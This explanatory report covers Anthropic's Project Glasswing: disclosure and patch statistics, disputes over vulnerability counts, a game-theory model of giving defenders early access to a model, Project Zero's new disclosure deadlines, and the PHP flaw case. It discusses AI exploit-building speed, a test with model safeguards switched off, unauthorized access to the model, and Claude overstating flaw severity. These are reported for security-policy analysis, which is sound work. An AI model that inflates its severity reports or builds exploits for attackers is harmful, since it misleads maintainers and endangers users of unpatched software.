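Project Glasswing's head start does not seem to have backfired badly. Disclosures more than doubled, which could have given attackers many new targets, since they can learn from published flaws. A standard scoring system rated the extra vulnerabilities about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and security researchers published working exploits roughly in proportion to the number of disclosures. But exploitation by attackers did not rise to match, perhaps because they can use only so many flaws at a time and pick the most profitable.

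Timing also limits what the study can show. Most attackers had no tool as good as Mythos Preview in these months, and their attacks relied largely on flaws they had found before the launch. Fixing a deeply buried flaw in April prevents attacks only once attackers have a tool that would have found it. One would therefore expect the number of attacks to be unchanged by the autumn whether or not the program was working. Mosk also could not see whether users had installed the patches.

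### Open-source software, from candidate to patch

Most partners search their own code in private. For open-source software, Anthropic does much of the searching itself and publishes counts of reports and patches. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had patched 97, according to figures Coopersmith relayed to a security mailing list. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) put the totals at 5,087 reports in 680 projects and 629 patches.

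| Stage | Findings by November 2 | What stops others from getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude lists a candidate | 37,966 | |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 | Too few reviewers |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 | False alarms |
| The maintainers get a report (3,225 of these skipped the review) | 5,087 | Too few people to write reports; flaws already known |
| The maintainers respond | 3,635 | Maintainers with too many reports |
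| The maintainers release a patch | 629 | The time it takes to write and test one; flaws they choose not to fix |

By far the largest loss comes at the start, because the six outside firms that check candidates had reached only about 17% of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. The firms reproduce each candidate, judge how serious it is and write the report.

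The firms rejected only about 6% of the candidates they did review. The rate could be higher across the whole list, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, and the rest may be weaker. The firms also confirm flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers would not bother to fix, such as those in code an attacker can rarely reach.

Reporting can also be delayed after a flaw is confirmed. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports had gone through their review. Some of the difference consists of flaws that people already knew about, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had also not yet had the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

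The last drop, from flaws reported to flaws patched, matters most for an offensive window because a report alone doesn't protect anyone. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still well within the usual 90-day deadline, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing flaws were overloaded.

The ninety-day deadline explains less of the gap between reports and patches as time passes. All 1,596 reports made by May 22 had passed it by late August. But the 629 patches released by November would cover fewer than half of those reports even if none were for later ones, and many must be. Anthropic may have missed some quiet fixes, and some early reports may have been repeats or flaws not worth fixing, but overload is still the most likely reason for most of the gap.

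### Why maintainers wanted fewer reports

Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of people, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, each of which someone had to read before rejecting it.

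Companies that repaired their own code had a much easier time than open-source maintainers. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using the public model Opus 4.7. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The two groups fixed different flaws, and many of the 2,100 may have been easy to fix, but the number of people available to make repairs seems to have mattered more than how good the model was.

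In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a much smaller effort of his own, which also suggests that the checking made the difference. His German site's scanning project had reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. The project double-checked each flaw and attached evidence that maintainers could follow before sending it to them. This work is probably harder to sustain across thousands of reports, and Anthropic lacked the people to do it.

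As part of its response, Anthropic announced a fund in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that offers $35 million in credits for using Claude to secure open-source software. The credits pay for more AI work, which could include sorting reports, drafting patches and finding more flaws, but they do not directly pay for the time of someone who knows the project. AI-written patches also need checking. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites tests in which such patches introduced new security problems.

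Its other response was to skip human review for projects that opt in. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on October 8. Participating projects receive free scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and the reports go straight to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot.

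Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objected that this solves a problem for Anthropic, but solves one for maintainers only if they have the time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that by early October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. By November 2, Anthropic's own count of unreviewed reports was 3,225. Anthropic said it had lowered the total because it had withdrawn some reports and because many others duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had evidently received the same flaw more than once.

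### Four hundred flaws or 129,000

The security company VulnCheck has been the program's most persistent critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year to November 9. Attackers had exploited two of them. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. Both counts can be right, because VulnCheck's includes only published CVEs that credit Anthropic.

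| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 442 (VulnCheck) | Published CVEs that credit Anthropic as the finder | Unpublished flaws, and those that partners found in their own products |
| 217 (VulnCheck) | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual open-source findings | Hundreds of patches that Anthropic counts elsewhere |
| 629 (Anthropic) | Open-source flaws patched after Anthropic reported them | Fixes that Anthropic has not noticed |
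| 129,000 (The Hacker News, quoting Anthropic) | Flaws that partners verified from April to July | Partners that did not answer Anthropic's survey, and whether anyone fixed the flaws |

VulnCheck's strongest-sounding claim is that Anthropic had produced 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Cornelißen pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 fixes. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and took the mismatch as a sign of careless record-keeping. He later claimed that only 15 more fixes arrived between September and November, but he used only the ledger. The dashboard shows 208 more, which is still few compared with the nearly 12,000 candidates that Anthropic added in the same period.

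VulnCheck also noted that entries marked as duplicates had jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the increase doesn't support VulnCheck's conclusion that other people find and fix flaws first when Anthropic delays reporting them. Garrity's September post provides better evidence for that concern, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also found that Claude exaggerates the severity of flaws. It rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same set.

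Curl's experience supports the complaint about workload. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said on November 6 that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose status VulnCheck gives, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited a decision. He had therefore rejected about three reports for each one he confirmed.

VulnCheck doubts the 94% rate of confirmed findings because of this. But VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner, which skips the outside firms' review, and the 94% applies only to findings those firms had reviewed. Earlier tools had also left few flaws to find in curl. According to Cornelißen, the project has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since October 26, because so many were arriving from all sources. Attackers can read those reports as soon as the maintainers can.

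The two exploited vulnerabilities are weak evidence in either direction. VulnCheck uses them to argue that the vulnerabilities Anthropic finds are of little use to attackers. But in Mosk's data, attackers exploited only about 1% of all vulnerabilities within three months of publication. At that rate, they would have exploited four or five of the 442, some of which are very recent. Some flaws may also have gone unexploited because users patched them in time.

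The figure of 129,000 is larger than the 93,450 CVEs published worldwide in the year to November 9. Most of the 129,000 flaws therefore never became separate public entries. Cloudflare, for example, had found 2,000 bugs by late May, but in Mosk's data it published no CVEs in April or May and about five from June to September. It runs most of its software on its own machines, so it can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything. JPMorganChase, another partner, published no CVEs in nearly three years. For such companies, CVE counts are almost useless for measuring what a head start achieved.

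Outsiders cannot check the 129,000 either. It comes from a survey of some of the partners, who verified the flaws themselves. Those flaws and the 5,500 verified in Anthropic's open-source scans together included more than 33,000 rated high or critical. Anthropic, quoted by The Hacker News, told readers to expect the true impact to be "at least five times higher", extrapolating to partners that had not supplied data.

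Anthropic sells the model and has a reputation to defend over its decision to withhold it. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen notes that its November post ends by advertising its products. He thinks this explains the post's sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong. Anthropic's claim would be easier to judge if the partners also published how many of the 129,000 flaws they had fixed, and how long that took.

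## A game-theory model of when to release a new model

Project Glasswing happened only once, so nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or kept it from the public until winter. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues compare such choices using a Stackelberg game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer commits to a release plan, and the other two then respond as well as they can.

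Developers' safety rules mostly set thresholds for releasing a model at all. Landolt and colleagues assume the developer is willing to release a model and ask when defenders and attackers should each get it. They conclude that defenders should have it first, for about three months if there is one flaw to fix and five and a half months if there are two. The case for giving defenders a head start is stronger than the case for either length.

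### The developer's options

The game lasts 48 rounds of one week each. At the start, both sides have an old AI model, and the developer has a new one that is at least as good at every relevant task. The developer chooses *W*, the number of rounds to keep the new model from the attacker.

| Policy | Defender uses | Attacker uses |
|---|---|---|
| Public release (*W* = 0) | The new model | The new model |
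| Defenders first (*W* = 1 to 48) | The new model | The old model for *W* rounds, then the new one |
| Embargo | The old model | The old model |

Only the second policy ever gives one side a better model than the other. The attacker never has the advantage under any of them.

### The race over each flaw

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which it can then use in every remaining round. Once the patch ships, the attacker can instead diff the patch, which takes a single step.

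In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on that side's AI model, and a side that fails can try again the next week. Shipping always succeeds but takes up a round. Landolt and colleagues estimated the five success rates for the other steps for a series of AI models.

| Step | Who takes it | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase |
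|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 | 41% |
| Build an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 | 86% |
| Build an exploit from the patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 | 71% |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 | 29% |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 | 28% |

The defender's own steps are more likely to succeed than the attacker's, but the defender has more of them. Mythos Preview's largest gains are in the attacker's steps.

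Using an exploit for one round does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as people install it:

*damage per round = 1 − coverage*

*coverage = 0.11 × rounds since the patch shipped, up to a maximum of 1*

The figure 0.11 is one ninth, so everyone is protected nine weeks after the patch ships. If the attacker has an exploit ready when the patch ships, it does 8/9 of a unit of damage a week later, 7/9 the week after, and so on, which adds up to another 4 units before everyone is protected.

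The attacker wants to maximize damage and the defender wants to minimize it. Each can see the other's progress on every flaw. Under these rules the game has a single value, which Landolt and colleagues find by working backward. They start with the last round, where the best moves are easy to determine because nothing can happen afterward. They use those results to work out what each position is worth in the round before, and so on back to the start.

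The developer's payoff is

*payoff = defender welfare − 0.05 × rounds withheld from the attacker*

Defender welfare is a negative number. Its size is the expected damage plus 0.05 for each step the defender attempts, which represents the cost of running the AI model. The second term is the developer's cost of delay, such as lost sales. An embargo counts as 48 rounds of delay. Landolt and colleagues solve the game for every possible *W* and pick the *W* with the highest payoff.

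### A worked example with one flaw

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues therefore give the expected time to get through all the steps as

*expected rounds = the sum of 1/rate over the steps*

With Opus 4.6, the attacker needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 rounds, or about 82 days, to have an exploit ready. The defender needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 + 1 = 13.2 rounds, or about 92 days, to ship a patch. The paper does not print these totals, but they follow from its rates, as do those for the other combinations. The last column gives the chance, derived from the same rules, that the patch ships in an earlier week than the exploit is ready.

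| Attacker has | Defender has | Exploit ready | Patch ships | First on average | Chance that the patch is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Day 82 | Day 92 | Attacker, by 10 days | 38% |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Day 50 | Day 71 | Attacker, by 22 days | 25% |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Day 82 | Day 71 | Defender, by 11 days | 49% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Day 50 | Day 92 | Attacker, by 43 days | 16% |

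(The differences use unrounded figures.) The last row extends Landolt and colleagues' analysis to a thief who copies a new model before any defender has it. None of their policies gives the attacker the better model.

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender saves 21 days and the attacker saves 32. The attacker's lead doubles from 10.3 days because the rate for building exploits rises three times as much, in percentage terms, as the rates for writing and testing patches. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's larger saving to the length of the defender's path, but that alone does not explain it. If all five rates had risen by the same 40%, the lead would have shrunk slightly, to 9.4 days.

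The paper's results for older AI models show the same thing. When both sides use OpenAI's GPT-4o, the formula estimates that the patch ships 32 days before the exploit is ready. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap is 11 days. The attacker first takes the lead with Claude Opus 4.5, by about 5 days. The defender's extra steps are a handicap, but the defender loses only once exploit building has improved enough. A new model that was mainly better at writing and testing patches might do little harm if everyone got it at once.

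In the third row, the defender has a head start and now wins on average, but only narrowly. Each step can take much more or less time than expected, so either side is almost equally likely to win the race over any one flaw. Even when the patch comes first, only about 17% of machines have it eleven days after it ships.

The example simplifies the full game. It leaves out that second stage, when users are installing the patch and the attacker can diff it, and the choices each side has to make when there are several flaws. It also assumes that nobody's AI model changes partway through.

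### How long the defenders should have it

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best policy is to let defenders go first for 24 rounds, or 168 days. This lowers attack frequency to 0.27, from 0.34 under public release. The paper does not define attack frequency, but it seems to be the share of rounds in which the attacker uses an exploit. If so, the attacker still strikes in about 13 of the 48 weeks, instead of 16.

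Defender welfare rises by 3.48 relative to public release, and the 24-round delay reduces the developer's payoff by 1.2, leaving the developer a net gain of 2.28. Holding the attacker at Opus 4.6 for longer would add little. If the gap between the two sides lasted throughout, attack frequency would be 0.26 and welfare would rise by 3.75, so 24 rounds already provide about 93% of the possible benefit.

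With one flaw, the best head start is 12 rounds, or 84 days. A defender with Mythos Preview can attempt only one step a week, so it takes about 10 rounds on average to ship one patch and about 20 to ship two. Each recommended head start makes sense because it is a little longer than the defender's average patching time.

Anthropic's actual head start of 63 days, or nine rounds, was shorter. After that long in the game, a defender with Mythos Preview would on average have needed another eight days to ship its first patch. The two lengths are not strictly comparable, however, because a public release in the game gives the attacker all of the new model's ability, which Fable 5's filter was meant to prevent. Landolt and colleagues leave such safeguards to future work.

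Landolt and colleagues also tested the case where both sides always have the same AI model. As both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. They call this a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in place. Damage may have grown, because part of the small improvement in welfare comes from defenders needing fewer attempts.

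To see how much the result depends on the exact rates, they drew 150 random sets of rates around their estimates for each new model and solved the one-flaw game again for each set. The table also includes the average time to ship a patch, from the formula above.

| Old and new model | Share of draws in which letting defenders go first is best | Median head start | Fewer attacks than under public release | Average time to ship a patch with the new model |
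|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 87% | 175 days | 41% | 147 days |
| o4-mini, Opus 4.5 | 85% | 133 days | 32% | 105 days |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 80% | 77 days | 14% | 92 days |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 95% | 84 days | 23% | 71 days |

The head start is most clearly worthwhile for Mythos Preview and least clearly for Opus 4.6, which was only slightly better than the model before it. For Mythos Preview, the middle 80% of recommended lengths run from 9 to 15 rounds, so Anthropic's 9 rounds are at the bottom of that range.

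Another test varied the five rates one at a time, from many starting points, to see which matter most. The rates of testing and writing patches had the largest effects on both attacks and defender welfare. This agrees with Project Glasswing's experience that finding flaws was much easier than getting them fixed. The result also suggests that a developer could help defenders more by improving its model's ability to test patches than its ability to find more flaws.

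The rate for patch diffing mattered least. The attacker uses patch diffing for up to 21% of its exploits with one flaw and 54% with two, but in these estimates it is about as fast as building an exploit from scratch, so the attacker loses little if either method gets slower. The attacker stops using patch diffing once users install patches quickly enough, which takes a coverage rate of about 0.45 per round. That rate would protect everyone in 16 days instead of 63.

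### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can look up the chance that an AI model will write a working patch in a given week, so Landolt and colleagues estimated the rates with the Delphi method. In this method, experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise their estimates. The experts were five personas played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The personas received hacking and programming benchmark results and each rated model's system card.

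Lorenz and Fritz, who also co-wrote *The Oracle's Gambit*, had tested this method in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the personas the other agents' scores, and asked them to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, much less than a simple average of the other scores would have been. The method's estimates of how much AI would help criminals with ransomware also roughly matched those of human experts, except on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers.

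This is reasonable evidence that language models can interpret benchmark results, but weaker evidence that they can estimate weekly success rates, for which there is no correct answer to check against. On one of the three benchmarks, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel could see. Mythos Preview is in a similar position because it is the strongest model in the series.

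The 150 random draws also probably understate the uncertainty, because they use the disagreement among the five personas as the margin of error. Lorenz and Fritz found that after discussion, personas run on the same language model differed by 0.5 percentage points, while the same persona run on different language models differed by 4.4. They recommend disagreement between language models as a better guide to uncertainty, but Landolt and colleagues ran the whole panel on GPT-5.1.

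The panel put Mythos Preview's rate of exploit building at just under twice that of Opus 4.6, but real tests suggest the jump was larger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger gap in the Firefox test, and on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. These results do not translate directly into weekly rates, but the size of the gap greatly affects the value of a head start. If Opus 4.6's true rate were 0.07 instead of 0.14, the attacker in the third row of the worked example would be ready on day 132 instead of day 82, and the defender's lead would be 61 days instead of 11.

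Something similar is true of patch diffing. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several of Anthropic's AI models the patches for 18 Firefox flaws, with safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight, the first in under an hour and all of them within about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 built one. The panel's rates would predict about five for Mythos Preview and three for Opus 4.6 in the first week. The game also gives the attacker the same chance of success after each failed week, so its average wait for Mythos Preview is 24 days. In the test, the model either succeeded within hours or ran out of its budget. Even a success rate of 100% would not reproduce successes within hours, since nothing in the game can take less than a week.

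The defender's steps in the game may also be too slow. Writing, testing and shipping a patch with Mythos Preview takes 48 days on average in the game, while maintainers in Project Glasswing needed about two weeks to fix a serious flaw once they started on it.

The nine weeks for installing a patch come from the *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2025) by Edgescan, a security-testing company. Edgescan found that software companies took 63 days on average to repair a vulnerability, the fastest of the 14 industries it studied, while construction companies were the slowest at 104 days. Landolt and colleagues use the 63 days as the time until everyone has the patch, but an average includes many organizations that take longer. If repair times were spread evenly from 0 to 126 days, the average would still be 63, but an exploit that was ready on shipping day would do 8.5 further units of damage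 instead of 4. Some organizations don't finish at all. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, 45.4% of the vulnerabilities found in a year were still open. The game therefore probably overstates how much shipping a patch protects.

The cost of delay has the weakest basis. Landolt and colleagues had no data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 because it is among those for which the best head start is neither zero nor the longest possible. The model therefore recommends an intermediate length partly because of this choice, and they acknowledge that the recommended number of weeks depends on it. At a cost above 0.145 per round, a 24-round head start would be worse for the developer than releasing the model to everyone immediately, although a shorter head start might still be better than both. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the developer cares fully about damage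 to other people. A company that cared less would choose a shorter head start than is best for society.

### Thousands of flaws, a leak and a rival

The game covers at most three flaws because it has to track every combination of their stages. Its definition allows about 36,000 states with one flaw, 26 million with two and 19 billion with three, though many of these cannot occur. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

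It is hard to say how the result would change with thousands of flaws. Going from one flaw to two doubled the recommended head start. If that continued, four flaws would take up the whole 48 weeks, but that growth mostly reflects the model's assumption that the defender can do only one thing a week. Real defenders work on many flaws at once, and so do attackers. In practice, the important number is how many flaws there are per person available to fix them.

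The game also has no step for checking a finding and passing it on, because the same defender finds the flaw and writes the patch. This roughly fits a company searching its own code, but for open-source software the missing step was the main bottleneck. By VulnCheck's count, only 9.8% of Project Glasswing's findings had reached a maintainer after five months. The game's single defender also cannot represent a program that gave about 50 organizations early access and left everyone else with older models.

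Full observation is a stranger assumption, because it lets the defender see which flaw the attacker is working on and fix that one first. Landolt and colleagues argue that this makes the defender too strong under every policy, so it does not explain why a head start helps. That is plausible with two flaws, but with thousands, a defender who cannot see the attacker will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody would have used, and a head start of a given length will prevent fewer attacks than the game implies. The attacker in the game is also too strong, because attacking takes no resources and it always tries to do as much damage as it can. Real attackers used only about 1% of published vulnerabilities within three months.

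Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get the new model before the developer releases it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) shows that this assumption is fragile, because it describes a group that gained access on the day of the announcement. If a real attacker had done the same, the worked example would have moved from its third row to its second, and a defender with an average lead of 11 days would have been 22 days behind. Anthropic would still have paid the cost of delay, and defenders outside the program would have had no access to the model.

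A rival can have the same effect by releasing a comparable model. In the game, the attacker has only Opus 4.6 until the developer releases the new model. But about two weeks after the April announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on some exploit-building tests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds rivals and leaks to a similar model and finds that the protection from a head start vanishes as attackers get substitutes faster.

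To account for this, the game can give the attacker the better model after *W* rounds or when a rival releases an equivalent, whichever comes first. If the developer knew the rival's release date, it would have no reason to choose a *W* that runs past that date, because each further round would lower its payoff without slowing the attacker. The change also makes an embargo much more dangerous. In the original game, an embargo keeps the two sides equal, but if attackers can get a rival's model and defenders are slower to adopt it, the embargo leaves those defenders 43 days behind, as in the last row of the worked example.

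## Patches, disclosure deadlines and the speed of attackers

Even if no rival catches up, defenders who use their head start to fix flaws can create openings for attackers. Attackers with older tools can learn about a flaw from its patch and exploit it before every user has installed the patch. Fixing more flaws creates more of these openings.

The length of each window depends partly on how quickly attackers can build an exploit from the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for previously unknown flaws, now assumes that attackers need almost no time. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls a delay of zero days between patch and exploit a reasonable though imperfect model. Under that model, the window lasts as long as the owner takes to install the patch.

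### Project Zero's old and new deadlines

Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on November 13, 2026. Since 2021, it had given software makers 90 days to release a patch. If a maker met that deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the patch. Otherwise, it published on day 90. Project Zero listed these terms on a question-and-answer page that it updated over the years (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a maker that needed up to 14 more days could ask for a grace period, which moved publication to day 120.

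Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whatever the maker has done by then. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The table shows how many days after the report the details come out.

| Maker releases the patch on | Old rule | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
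| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 150 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Project Zero's old rule already allowed it to publish unfixed flaws, although *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) presents this as the main change. For now, a maker that patches quickly gets more secrecy than before. The main change comes in 2028, when a maker that takes 85 days to patch a flaw will release the patch 55 days after the details are published.

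Google sets a shorter deadline of seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. Project Zero may also publish early if someone else has already published the flaw or if the maker asks it to. It will still occasionally allow more time for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

### Why Project Zero changed the rule, and what makers objected to

Silvanovich argues that language models have weakened the case for both parts of the old rule. The 90 days made sense if attackers were unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, but attackers now search faster, and several people are more likely to find the same flaw. Withholding the details for another 30 days makes less sense if attackers can get them from the patch, because the delay then mainly gives users a false sense of secrecy.

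The old rule had also become hard to apply. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it often had to write to a software maker several times before they agreed on whether a flaw was fixed. With a set date, the two sides don't need to agree on this and can automate the process.

Severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, so Project Zero doesn't give makers longer to fix less severe ones. This reasoning leaves out the harm of publishing a flaw before it has a patch, which is greater when the flaw is severe. Silvanovich answers that the team reports only flaws with a substantial and demonstrated effect on security.

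Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted the makers it reports the most flaws to. They mainly worried that a sudden change would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands while makers were still learning to repair faster. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, and that makers that couldn't meet the deadline would stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the period in steps. The gradual change helps only if makers have become much faster by 2028, and it doesn't stop engineers from putting Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws.

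A 30-day deadline would be especially hard for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, who were already far behind on the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic sets its own deadlines, but if it adopted a strict 30-day rule without first reducing that backlog, it would publish many unfixed flaws.

### What happened with PHP

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, provide a rough test of these arguments. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit found one of them in 2024. PHP's developers could not agree on a fix, partly because the options risked breaking other people's software. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling.

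Researchers scanned PHP with Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools in 2026, and on August 11 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. After the reports made the danger clear, the PHP Foundation's security team made the repair its top priority. An advance in exploit building can therefore make an old bug report urgent, even if nobody finds a new flaw. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the two flaws in their own audits, which supports Silvanovich's point about several people finding the same thing.

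The patches came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report. A strict 60-day deadline would have made the details public 11 days before the patches, and a 30-day deadline would have done so 41 days before. Project Zero had not reported these flaws, so its rule did not apply, but the makers' main objection looks sound here. However, the developers had known about one flaw since 2024, and a firm deadline might have forced them to make the decision they kept putting off.

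Rumours of the vulnerability spread on social media on October 19, shortly before the planned release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Others began trying to reproduce the attack, so the developers brought the release forward by a day. According to the foundation, the security company Chainguard then published software containing the fix early on October 21, before the official release. Attackers could study the fix while almost all PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

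Chainguard had the patch early so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between when a software maker finishes a fix and when the companies that build on its software pass it to their users. Sharing patches in advance shortens this gap, but each company that receives one could leak it.

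### How quickly attackers and owners act

The security company WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws on the day of the release (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported the first apparent success on October 27, which the AI company Perplexity recorded on decoy servers. Greig's article includes a count of PHP servers by VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious files and websites. The table adds earlier figures from Mosk's study and Edgescan's report.

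| Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Time from patch to first reported attempts | Same day | The two PHP flaws, as seen by WatchTowr |
| Time from patch to first confirmed success | Six days or less | The two PHP flaws, on Perplexity's decoy servers |
| Share of flaws that attackers were using before publication | About 1% | 13 organizations in Mosk's study, before Project Glasswing |
| Share of servers with the latest PHP release just before the emergency patches | Under 2% | 5.1 million internet addresses |
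| Average time to repair a vulnerability | 63 to 104 days, depending on the industry | 14 industries in Edgescan's 2025 report |

The first two rows describe the same case. It roughly supports Project Zero's assumption, since attackers started trying at once. But they seem to have taken up to six days to succeed, even though they had seen a leaked video and had an early copy of the fix for some hours. Someone may have succeeded sooner without being noticed. The time was closer to zero in Anthropic's test on Firefox patches, but that test used Mythos Preview with its safeguards off, which ordinary attackers did not have.

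Owners are clearly slower. The PHP count is only a rough guide to their patching habits, because a server's version number doesn't always show which fixes it has, and VirusTotal did not confirm that each server was vulnerable. Still, at least 758,000 of the addresses, about 15%, ran versions so old that PHP no longer repairs them. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced patches for four versions, the oldest of which was 8.2. Anyone with an earlier version had to upgrade or find other protection. Cisco's security research group Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

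The offensive window for those systems does not close on its own. On the day of the release, some companies and governments closed it without a patch by taking hundreds of websites offline. Project Zero wants software makers to prepare less disruptive measures, such as temporarily turning off the part of a program that contains the flaw.

### Old flaws are still enough for most attackers

Attackers who can build an exploit within days won't necessarily do so. Writing in September, the security practitioner Sanabria (2026) said in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. His best guess was that flaws patched years earlier still gave criminals all the access they needed, so they had no reason to pay for new ones. He offers no data, but his observation is consistent with Mosk's counts, in which the number of partners' flaws that attackers had found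 first did not rise after April.

The PHP flaws partly fit this pattern. Jones noted that earlier warnings had been slow to come true and that security researchers faced growing criticism for them. On November 18, US officials told Congress that they saw no sign of adversaries exploiting the time organizations needed to install patches (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). But Google reported the same month that attackers were using language models to study patches and exploit the flaws they fixed.

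Sanabria's explanation also suggests that the calm could end quickly. He expects criminals to adopt AI as soon as it can carry out a whole attack cheaply, since they choose whatever takes the least effort. If attacks on old flaws still work, it is because so many owners have not installed the patches. A shorter disclosure deadline would not help those owners, because they already have a patch available.

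### When secrecy delays the repair

The developers of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, relaxed the secrecy they keep before a patch is released. They used to prepare security releases under an embargo, during which only the project's technical steering committee could use the shared test servers. Nobody could test a fix there until the embargo began, so fixes written weeks or months earlier often failed at the last moment.

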